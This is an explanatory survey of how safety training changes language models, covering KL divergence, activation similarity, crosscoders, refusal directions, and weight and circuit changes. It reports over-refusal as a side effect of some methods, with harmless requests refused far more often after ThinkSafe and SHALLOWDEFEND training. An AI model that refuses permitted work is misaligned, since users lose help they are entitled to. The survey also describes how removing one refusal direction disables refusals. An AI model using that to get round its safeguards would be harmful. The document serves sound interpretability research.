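Some of this late difference seems to matter for safety. At each step, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them than the tuned model did. This cut harmful continuations from 47.5 percent to 0.2 percent. If the two models had agreed completely after the opening, there would have been no difference to enlarge. The result is some evidence against Young's prediction that late changes are unrelated to harm, but the continuations followed only four harmful tokens, so it is weak evidence about positions much further in.

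### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length. The answer may then start hundreds of tokens into the output, so a change near the start of the answer could be far from the start of the output.

Where the change falls in a response depends on the training. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measures the KL divergence between several safety-tuned reasoning models and their base models. For two earlier methods, STAR-1 and SafeChain, the divergence was either low throughout the reasoning or declined steadily. For the paper's own method, it stayed higher throughout. However, the comparison comes from the team that developed the new method, and a new style of reasoning could raise the divergence without making the model safer.

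Some rewards should favour a deeper change because they depend on much more than the opening. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) score whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful. Different continuations of the same opening can earn very different scores, so the cancellation in the formula doesn't occur.

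In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately concentrated the change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then reply. The KL divergence between each model before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply.

One of their two rewards depended only on whether the decision was right for the conversation and whether any reply followed. All non-empty replies after a given decision therefore earned the same reward, which is the condition under which the formula leaves the continuation unchanged. Even before training, forcing the decision to "refuse" always produced a safe reply, much as a refusal phrase did with Qi and colleagues' base models. Training with this reward raised the Llama model's average rate of safe responses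 from 66.3 to 90.4 percent on conversations designed to wear down its refusals. The model also wrongly refused harmless requests more often, with the rate on one test rising from 8.0 to 20.4 percent.

Some of the change reached the reply itself, not just the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the trained model still gave safer replies than the starting model. The starting models had already been through safety training, so this comparison shows only what an extra round added, not the full difference from a base model.

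Written reasoning may matter less to a model's decision to refuse than it appears to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026) studied four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model produce eight final responses from that point. On a scale where 0 means all eight agree on whether to refuse and 1 means an even split, the average disagreement was below 0.2. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful.

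The reasoning sometimes shifted from sentences that favoured refusal to sentences that favoured compliance, or the reverse. Between 71 and 92 percent of these shifts had no statistically detectable effect on the outcome. The rest usually moved the outcome in the same direction as the text, so deliberation happens, but rarely.

### Does a change in few tokens mean little computation?

A model's internal computation might change a great deal even if its predictions change at only one position. For example, a model that learns to tell whether a large number is prime may change only its prediction of the word "yes" or "no", but working out that answer can take a lot of computation.

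A change that affects only the first words of a response could still involve many layers of the network. Before a transformer writes anything, every layer has processed every token of the prompt. By then the network may have inferred what the user wants, whether the request is part of a story and how much harm an answer could do. The KL divergence at the first token measures how far fine-tuning moved the final probabilities, but a larger gain on an existing path, a new detector or a rewritten path could all move them equally far.

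A change at every token need not be complicated. Wang and colleagues' boost altered the prediction at each position of a response with the same 50 additions and involved no judgement of the request.

Ri and colleagues found direct evidence that much of the judgement about whether to refuse comes before the first word. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict whether a model would end up refusing, using the activations in the model's final layer at the first token of its reasoning. Across the four models, the classifier had a 0.84 to 0.95 chance of ranking a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that saw only the token did barely better than guessing, so the information was in the activations and not in the word. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

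The classifier may be predicting refusal from features that accompany it but don't cause it. Still, together with the stable outcomes after a fifth of the reasoning, its result makes it likely that processing the request largely determines whether these models refuse. Training can change this, since the classifier's score fell by an average of 0.11 after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models.

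Comparing the effects of training on harmful and harmless requests is a better test of whether it improved the model's judgement. A model that has only become readier to refuse will refuse more of both, while one that has become better at detecting harm should separate them. When Ri and colleagues applied a method called ThinkSafe to Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell from 86.9 to 30.9 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0 to 44.6 percent. The odds of refusal rose about 15-fold for harmful requests and 13-fold for harmless ones, which is close to what a uniform push towards refusal would produce.

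Another method, RAPO, did make Olmo-3-7B-Think more selective. It multiplied the odds of refusal by about 11 for harmful requests and 4 for harmless ones. These averages can hide differences between prompts, and the greater selectivity could come from a new detector or from greater use of an old one. Ri and colleagues applied their classifiers only to the final layer of models that had finished training, so their results don't show which layers form the judgement or whether the base model already formed it.

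## How similar the model's internals are before and after

Researchers can give the same text to a base model and its tuned version and compare the activations layer by layer. If safety training has built a lot of new computation, the activations should differ, at least on harmful requests. But the same safety-trained model can look almost unchanged by one measure and considerably changed by another.

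### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure uses the angle between an activation vector from before training, $h$, and the matching one from after, $h'$:

$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

Suppose training adds a shift of length 0.2 at right angles to an activation vector of length 1. The new vector has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.04} \approx 1.02$, so its cosine similarity to the original is $1/1.02 \approx 0.98$. Suppose also that a later layer uses only the component along the shift, and that the model refuses whenever this component exceeds 0.1. Training raises the component from 0 to 0.2, so the model switches from complying to refusing even though the cosine similarity is 0.98.

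Cosines can also be high for reasons unrelated to training. A transformer's activations often share a large component regardless of the text. If that component makes up nine-tenths of each activation's squared length, two activations with nothing else in common still have a cosine of 0.9. If training lowers the cosine between the remaining parts from 1 to 0.8, the overall cosine falls only from 1 to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$.

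### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets of activations and removes the shared average first. Researchers run the same inputs through both models and put the activations into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

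where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Rotating all of one model's activations doesn't change it. This solves part of the problem with the matrix $Q$, which can make two networks with identical behaviour look different inside, but only when $Q$ is a rotation.

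CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose a base model's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, topic with variance 10 and tone with variance 1. Training keeps the topic signal but replaces the tone signal with an unrelated harm signal of the same variance. CKA is then $10^2/(10^2 + 1^2)$, or 0.99, even though one of the two signals is new.

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina et al., 2026) found that CKA was similarly insensitive in real models. The paper compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further on preferences, in four model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters. CKA varied by only 8 percent of its average across concepts such as "justice" and "war", while the paper's own measure, which tracks how activations rotate from layer to layer, varied by 64 percent. Greater variation doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, and the comparison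 comes from the new measure's designers. The starting models were also already instruction-tuned, so the results don't cover the whole change from a base model.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into parts that people may be able to interpret. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

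$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $z_i$ are zero for a given token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. To compare two models, they can run both sets of activations through the same dictionary and take the cosine similarity between the two lists of $z_i$.

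In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra trained a copy of Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, then compared it with the original model on 100 other harmful requests. Each activation vector has 1,152 entries, and the dictionary has 262,144 features.

| Layer (of 26) | Cosine of activations | Cosine of features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
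| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Most of the change came early in training. After 400 examples, feature similarity at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.762. The change from safety training wasn't unusually large. At the same layer, similarity fell to 0.708 in a copy trained on mathematics and to 0.557 in one trained on logical inference.

Some of the gap between the two columns probably comes from how the dictionary works. It subtracts the constant $b$ before computing features, which can remove much of the component that all activations share. Each feature also stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small shift can switch some features on or off. Chopra didn't run a control to measure how far shifting the original activations by the same amount in random directions lowers feature similarity, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 0.707 reflects a change in meaning.

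Chopra also reports that safety training disrupted features earlier in the network than the other tasks did. For safety training, Chopra counted 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while each of the other tasks had at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. But Chopra first picked out the directions of change that disrupted unusually many features, then listed ten features for each, so the counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by feature similarity, layer 22 changed most, so these results don't establish that safety training acts unusually early.

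The experiment has two other limits. The original model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how extra safety training affects an assistant but not what turns a base model into one. The dictionary was also made before the safety training, so it has no feature for any concept that training created. Such a concept would appear as an odd mixture of old features or be missing from the reconstruction. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model and looking at which features change.

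### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single set of features for both models from the start. Each feature has one strength, $z_i$, but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{tuned}}.$$

If $d_i^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature helps reconstruct only the tuned model's activations, so training may have added it.

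Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used a crosscoder to compare the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Of a million features, four to five thousand, or about half a percent, were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features pointed in closely matching directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the match was poor or even negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

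These figures suggest that Claude's fine-tuning, only part of which was for safety, left most of the model's features in place. But a count of features doesn't measure their importance, and a single feature that triggers refusals could matter more than thousands of others. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary and couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things.

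Some of the apparently new features were artefacts of the method. To keep the number of active features small, the early crosscoders penalised the length of each feature's direction in each model. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the tuned model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length, the crosscoder chooses the base length $w \geq 0$ that minimises

$$(0.1 - w)^2 + 0.2\,w.$$

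The best choice for the base model is $w = 0$, while the same calculation for the tuned model gives 0.9. The feature then looks exclusive to the tuned model, even though the base model has a weaker version of it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature in the tuned model and other features in the base model. To detect both problems, they measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original method had found 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed this test. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, and most of the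 exclusive features found with this rule passed.

Some of those features concern refusal and are the kind of detector that gating would require. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another is active when a user says they dislike French people, but not when a user asks about building a bomb.

The new features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's usual predictions. Over the second to tenth tokens of a response, adding the more exclusive half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50 percent of the gap between the models, while adding the less exclusive half closed 6 percent. Not all of this effect concerns harm, because 40 percent of the exclusive features were active mainly on the markers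 that separate a user's message from the model's reply, which a base model has little reason to learn.

Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Suppose the base model has a "danger" feature that is active on news reports but not on questions, and training makes it active on dangerous questions too. On those questions, the feature is active only in the tuned model, so the crosscoder may list it as new. Because of this limit, which Minder and colleagues acknowledge, their results can't show whether training built the harm detectors or extended older ones.

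### Truthfulness and refusal

Researchers can also follow individual properties through training. Du and colleagues did this for truthfulness and refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. Their truthfulness direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They used the base model's direction to classify statements as true or false from the Instruct model's activations. On six sets of statements, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the Instruct direction's, and it was higher on three. On statements about which country a city is in, for example, the base direction scored 95.9 percent and the Instruct direction 94.7. The base direction also worked about as well as the Instruct direction for switching the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false".

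Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues took refusal directions from the base model, the Instruct model and a separately fine-tuned version of the same base model. They removed each direction from the Instruct model's activations on harmful requests and added it to the activations on harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests that the Instruct model refused.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
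|---|---|---|
| No change | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct model | 1 | 100 |
| Separately tuned version | 36 | 98 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |

For Llama, the researchers took the base model's refusal direction four tokens from the end of the prompt and the Instruct model's at the last token, and the two models used different prompt formats. These differences could lower the measured similarity even without any change in how the models represent refusal.

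Two other model pairs avoid the mismatch in position. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the tuned model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero, while removing the base direction left them at 87 percent, so position can't be the whole explanation. In the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base direction cut these refusals from 85 percent to 13, nearly as low as the 4 percent reached by removing the tuned direction. But the base direction was much less effective at causing refusals of harmless requests, producing a refusal rate of 27 percent, compared with 68 percent for the tuned direction.

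Comparisons of training stages and methods also suggest that fine-tuning has a large effect on the refusal direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds no working refusal direction in the base model in a series of OLMo checkpoints, but one is present after supervised fine-tuning and changes little in later stages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three training methods in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods.

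### Does a new direction need new computation?

Safety training could produce these results either by building refusal from scratch or by strengthening a signal that the base model already has.

Suppose the average difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests is $(2, 0.5)$, where the first number measures the topic of the request and the second is a weak signal that leads to refusal. If training leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by 16, the difference becomes $(2, 8)$. The cosine similarity between these two "refusal directions" is only 0.47, even though training amplified an existing signal and added nothing new.

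Removing the base model's direction from the tuned model lowers the refusal signal from 8 to 7.1, so the tuned model would probably keep refusing. Removing the tuned model's direction from the base model changes the weak signal from 0.5 to −0.4, which would end its refusals. Reweighting alone can therefore make a direction transfer well from the tuned model to the base but badly the other way. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which the transfer from tuned to base models succeeded.

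Researchers find the direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. In a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, the contrast captures the decision to refuse. The Llama base model refused only 21 percent of them, so its contrast mostly captures what the requests are about. Removing the direction found in the base model from that same model only reduced refusals from 21 to 17 percent, so the direction is a poor measure of what makes the base model refuse.

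The best way to find a refusal signal that predates safety training is to look for the tuned model's refusal direction in the base model. Arditi and colleagues did this and report that base models already express it, which suggests that safety training repurposes something from pretraining. Base models do sometimes refuse. Newer ones may have learned this from chatbot transcripts in their training data, but a comment on *base llms refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, refused 13 percent of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were "incompetent". Because a prompt doesn't change the weights, Pythia must already have been able to produce these refusals. But they are weak evidence that the model detects harm, since a model that claims to be incompetent may do so for harmless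 requests too.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues found that erasing a single direction from each model's activations largely stopped 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from refusing harmful requests. If refusal depends on so little of the activation space, safety training might only need to make a small addition to the model or change the strength of paths already inside it, though later papers complicate this inference.

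*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of typically 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, all in tuned models. These values are hard to interpret because most of the directions came from subtracting the same average for harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for harmless requests lay at equal distances from a common centre, in directions at right angles to one another, the two refusal directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

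The steering experiments by Joad and colleagues are more informative. Adding any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests they would normally turn down for other reasons, such as missing information. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with a larger number of specialised ones.

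*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds sets of up to five perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and any positive mixture of the directions in a set controls refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) supports the simpler account that a single direction controls refusal, but only for harmful requests. The refusal directions for these requests were highly consistent across tasks, and removing one general direction cut the refusal rate from 68 to 20 percent.

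Five directions are still very few in a space with thousands of dimensions. The step at which a model commits to refusing is probably simple, and a small change in strength or a small gate could control it. But a direction carries only the result of a judgement, so a model could use many layers of new computation to decide whether a request is harmful and still represent its conclusion along one direction.

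### Political opinions in Llama

Tam (2026, *The Neutral Mask*) looked for the same kind of change outside safety, in how Llama 3.1 8B handles politics. Tam trained a classifier on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction running from Democratic to Republican. Tam then gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences and measured each sentence's position along that direction. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the Instruct model. The base model often took a side when completing political sentences, while the Instruct model set out several points of view.

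Tam concludes that training disconnected partisan knowledge from the model's output but left the knowledge in place. There is good evidence that the knowledge remains. The classifier, given the Instruct model's activations, had a 93.5 percent chance of ranking a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one. There is also some evidence of a disconnection. When Tam added a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric to both models' activations, the base model's output ridiculed federal diversity programmes, while the Instruct model's output still described them neutrally.

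Tam also found that the added features moved the partisan score equally in both models, and takes this as a sign that the representation still responds in the Instruct model. This argument is weaker, because adding a vector to an activation changes its score by a fixed amount in any network, so the scores had to move equally.

The models overlapped much less when compared with a sparse autoencoder. Across the 84 sentences, 706 features were active in the base model and 244 in the Instruct model. For a given sentence, the two models shared an average of only 18 of their 64 active features. Five features for partisan arguments were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. Yet political party was still easy to read from the Instruct model's activations on tweets. Low feature similarity on one set of prompts is therefore poor evidence that training has removed information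 from the model.

Tam didn't train a classifier on the base model, so the base scores may partly measure something other than partisanship. The base model may also have used a different political direction from the Instruct model's. The comparison covers all of Llama's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the training that made the model politically neutral.

### What high similarity can support

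High similarity is good evidence that training has preserved information in roughly its old form, but weaker evidence about how the model uses that information. Swapping activations between models tests this use more directly. Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one token and layer at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards "true". The tokens and layers where it did so were almost the same in the Llama base and Instruct models, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

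They then copied activations from one model to the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned model can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but it has also developed representations that the base model's later layers can't use properly. The near-perfect correlations did not reveal this difference.

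High similarity is therefore evidence against the idea that safety training reshapes the whole model. It is equally consistent with reweighting and gating, because either can work through a small shift along a direction that later layers use. It also doesn't rule out that training has reshaped one dangerous ability, because most of the text in these comparisons doesn't require such an ability, and a tuned model refuses a harmful request before it would need to use it.

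A more revealing test would be to run harmful requests through both models, replace all of the tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and see whether the tuned model still refuses. If it does, the base model had already computed enough by that layer for the tuned model's later layers to recognise the harm. If it complies, the tuned model's earlier layers must produce something that is missing or much weaker in the base model's activations. Repeating the swap at every layer would show where training made the difference.

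## Which weights and circuits change

Because a layer's activations can change even when its weights don't, researchers compare weights to find where training changed the model. But a changed weight is hard to interpret by itself, so the most useful studies also examine which inputs the change affects.

### A small model that learns to refuse

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain and colleagues built an artificial task and chose exactly which inputs were unsafe. Harm often depends on the combination of verb and object. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. Each input therefore has two task tokens, which act as verbs, and 15 to 25 text tokens, which act as objects. Each task token stands for a rule that replaces every symbol with another, and the model has to apply both rules to the text. If one rule turns *a*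 into *c* and the other turns *c* into *b*, the correct output for *a* is *b*.

The text comes in two kinds. Of the ten task tokens that appear in safety training, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and six are safe with one kind of text and unsafe with the other. For most inputs, safety therefore depends on both the task and the text. For unsafe inputs, safety training teaches the model to output the same "null" token at every position, much as chat models give stock refusals.

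The model was a six-layer transformer with about three million weights. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an "unlearning" method that raises the probability of the null output and lowers that of the original answer. Every version was at least 98.6 percent accurate on safe inputs and at least 99.6 percent accurate on unsafe ones.

They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. They concentrated on the first matrix of the MLP block in the last two layers, because safe and unsafe activations were furthest apart in the deeper layers. Any such change is a sum of rank-one updates:

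$$\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i.$$

Each update responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and writes to one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest updates come first.

Unsafe inputs had much larger components along the leading $v_i$ than safe inputs did, so $\Delta W$ changed the layer's output for unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. We would expect this from gating, in which training adds a detector. But the matrix is late in the network, and its input may already contain a harm signal from earlier layers. In that case, the detector could be just a new connection to that signal.

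After DPO, the activations of unsafe inputs also became simpler, with a single direction in the last layer holding about 62 percent of their variance, compared with 12 percent for safe inputs. Most of the change came from growth along that direction. The model now has to produce the same output for every unsafe input, while safe inputs still require many different outputs.

To test whether $\Delta W$ causes the refusals, the researchers set the weights to $W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moved the safe and unsafe clusters apart. Raising it past 1 made the supervised model, the weakest of the three, more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) without harming its performance on safe inputs. The strength of refusal can therefore be adjusted like the gain in the toy network, but here the gain scales something that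 training added.

### Outside the layer's old range

The directions $u_i$ lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the old matrix could produce. A change like this can be very small. Suppose a matrix receives two numbers, topic and harm, and produces three, of which the third is always zero:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

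A harmless input $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 0, 0)$ before and after training. A harmful input $(1, 1)$ gives $(1, 1, 0)$ before training and $(1, 1, 0.1)$ after. Those last two outputs have a cosine similarity above 0.997, but the old matrix's third output was zero for every possible input.

This complicates the idea that safety training reuses what the model already does. In the example, training reuses the harm signal in the input but maps it to an output the layer could not produce before. In the terms of the cursor experiments, this is outside-manifold learning on a tiny scale. However, the output may not be new for the rest of the network, because the MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each number after this matrix, and that function could already produce patterns outside the matrix's range.

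The measurement also needs a baseline, because an update unrelated to safety could easily score about 0.87, where 1 means entirely outside the old range. This matrix maps 192 inputs to 768 outputs, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. On average, a random direction therefore has only a quarter of its squared length inside that range, which leaves a length of about $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, outside it.

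The safety updates lay much further outside the old range than the update to a copy of the model that received further ordinary instruction training. This is good evidence that the effect isn't only a result of the layer's shape. It doesn't show that the effect is specific to safety, because the copy was trained on something it could already do, while the safety-trained models had to learn a new response. A stricter control would teach the model a harmless new response, such as giving the null token for one safe task.

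The second matrix of the MLP block turns the 768 numbers back into 192. A matrix of that shape can usually reach every direction in its output space, so a random update would lie mostly inside the old range. Jain and colleagues report the same pattern there as in the first matrix, and this makes the second result harder to dismiss than the first. They defined the old range as the directions that held 99 percent of the old matrix's squared size, so the directions outside it are ones the old weights hardly used.

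The evidence from real models is weaker. Meta didn't release a version of Llama 2 with instruction training but no safety training, so the researchers had to compare the base model with the finished chat model. Their $\Delta W$ for Llama 2 7B includes every change made after pretraining. The first MLP matrix in that model turns 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so even a random direction would score about 0.79. The activations are more useful. As in the small model, those for unsafe requests moved further from their old range than those for safe requests.

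### How preference training reduces toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how a different kind of safety training changed a real but small language model, GPT-2 medium. They used DPO to make it less likely to continue a text with insults and obscenities. The model didn't refuse anything, so the results may not apply to refusals.

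Their analysis splits each MLP block into neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ compares the input with its key vector, $k_i$, and a nonlinear function $f$ turns the result into an activation, $m_i$. The neuron then multiplies its value vector, $v_i$, by $m_i$ and adds the product to the residual stream. (This $v_i$ is not the one in the previous equation.) The keys and values are part of the model's weights.

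The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's. Several of these vectors raised the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting a multiple of one of them from the last layer's activations cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, compared with 0.208 after DPO.

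DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The toxic neurons activated less, however, which they attribute to many small weight changes in different layers that together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates those neurons. The model kept its ability to write toxic text, but DPO bypassed it.

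Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction in toxicity came from the toxic neurons. They took the model from before DPO, set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO, and measured toxicity again. Changing only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity reproduced 24 percent of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16 percent in Mistral 7B, 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2 percent in Gemma 2 2B. This suggests that lower activation in these neurons doesn't explain most of the effect.

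The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Some value vectors point towards toxicity and others away from it, and a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. A neuron can therefore make the output less toxic in four ways:

- a toxic neuron with a positive activation becomes less active;
- a toxic neuron with a negative activation becomes more negative;
- an anti-toxic neuron with a positive activation becomes more active;
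- an anti-toxic neuron with a negative activation becomes less negative.

Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons changed in ways that pushed the output away from toxicity, while the rest pushed it towards toxicity. DPO's effect was the small difference between these two large sums.

The table gives the share of DPO's reduction in toxicity that Yang and colleagues reproduced as they added each group of neurons.

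| Neurons set to their values after DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| And anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| And toxic, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| And anti-toxic, positive | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The totals in the last row should overstate the effect, as they did in two of the models, because the groups include only neurons that moved in the helpful direction. The first row is more important. Toxic neurons with positive activations, the ones in the original explanation, account for very little in the three newer models. That explanation works best for GPT-2 medium, the only model in the original study.

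In both papers, the value vectors barely change, and DPO mostly changes how strongly the model uses each one. The newer analysis shows that this reweighting involves a very large number of neurons, so there may be no single component that controls toxicity. Yang and colleagues also shifted activations directly, without changing any weights, and reduced toxicity about as much as DPO does. Reweighting neurons is therefore enough to produce the effect, although DPO must still have changed something that sets the new activations.

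### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same circuit in a base model and three fine-tuned versions of it. None of the three was fine-tuned for safety, but the study addresses the same question of whether training builds new computation.

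In the object-tracking task, the model read seven statements such as "the apple is in box F" and then had to complete "Box F contains the". To find the circuit in Llama 7B, the researchers ran the model on a scrambled version of the task and copied activations from that run into the normal one, one connection at a time. A connection mattered if copying its activation made the correct answer less likely. The resulting circuit has 72 attention heads in four groups. Some work out the position of the right box in the text, and others use that position to fetch the object.

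They then kept these 72 heads working in each model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. The old circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and it worked better than before in the two arithmetic models. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the circuit in a fine-tuned model into the base model, the base model improved too, so the two models must represent positions in similar ways. They conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

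Arithmetic training strengthened the old circuit and also brought about a hundred more heads into it. Accuracy rose by 16 points, but the old heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of them. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads already existed in the base model, so this could be a different kind of reuse, but they weren't part of this circuit before.

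The test compares heads but doesn't directly compare the connections between them, so the same 72 heads could pass information to one another differently after training and still score well. The study also counts every MLP block as part of the circuit, so it can't show whether those blocks changed. A model could also keep its circuits for carrying out requests and gain a new gate that controls whether they run, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports for refusal.

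### Does safety have its own part of weight space?

If safety training added a separate component, it might occupy its own set of directions in the weights. Developers could then protect those directions when fine-tuning the model for something else. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models.

One study subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the main output directions of the difference. It then fine-tuned the aligned models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. About the same share of the weight change lay along those directions in both cases. If the directions were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful training.

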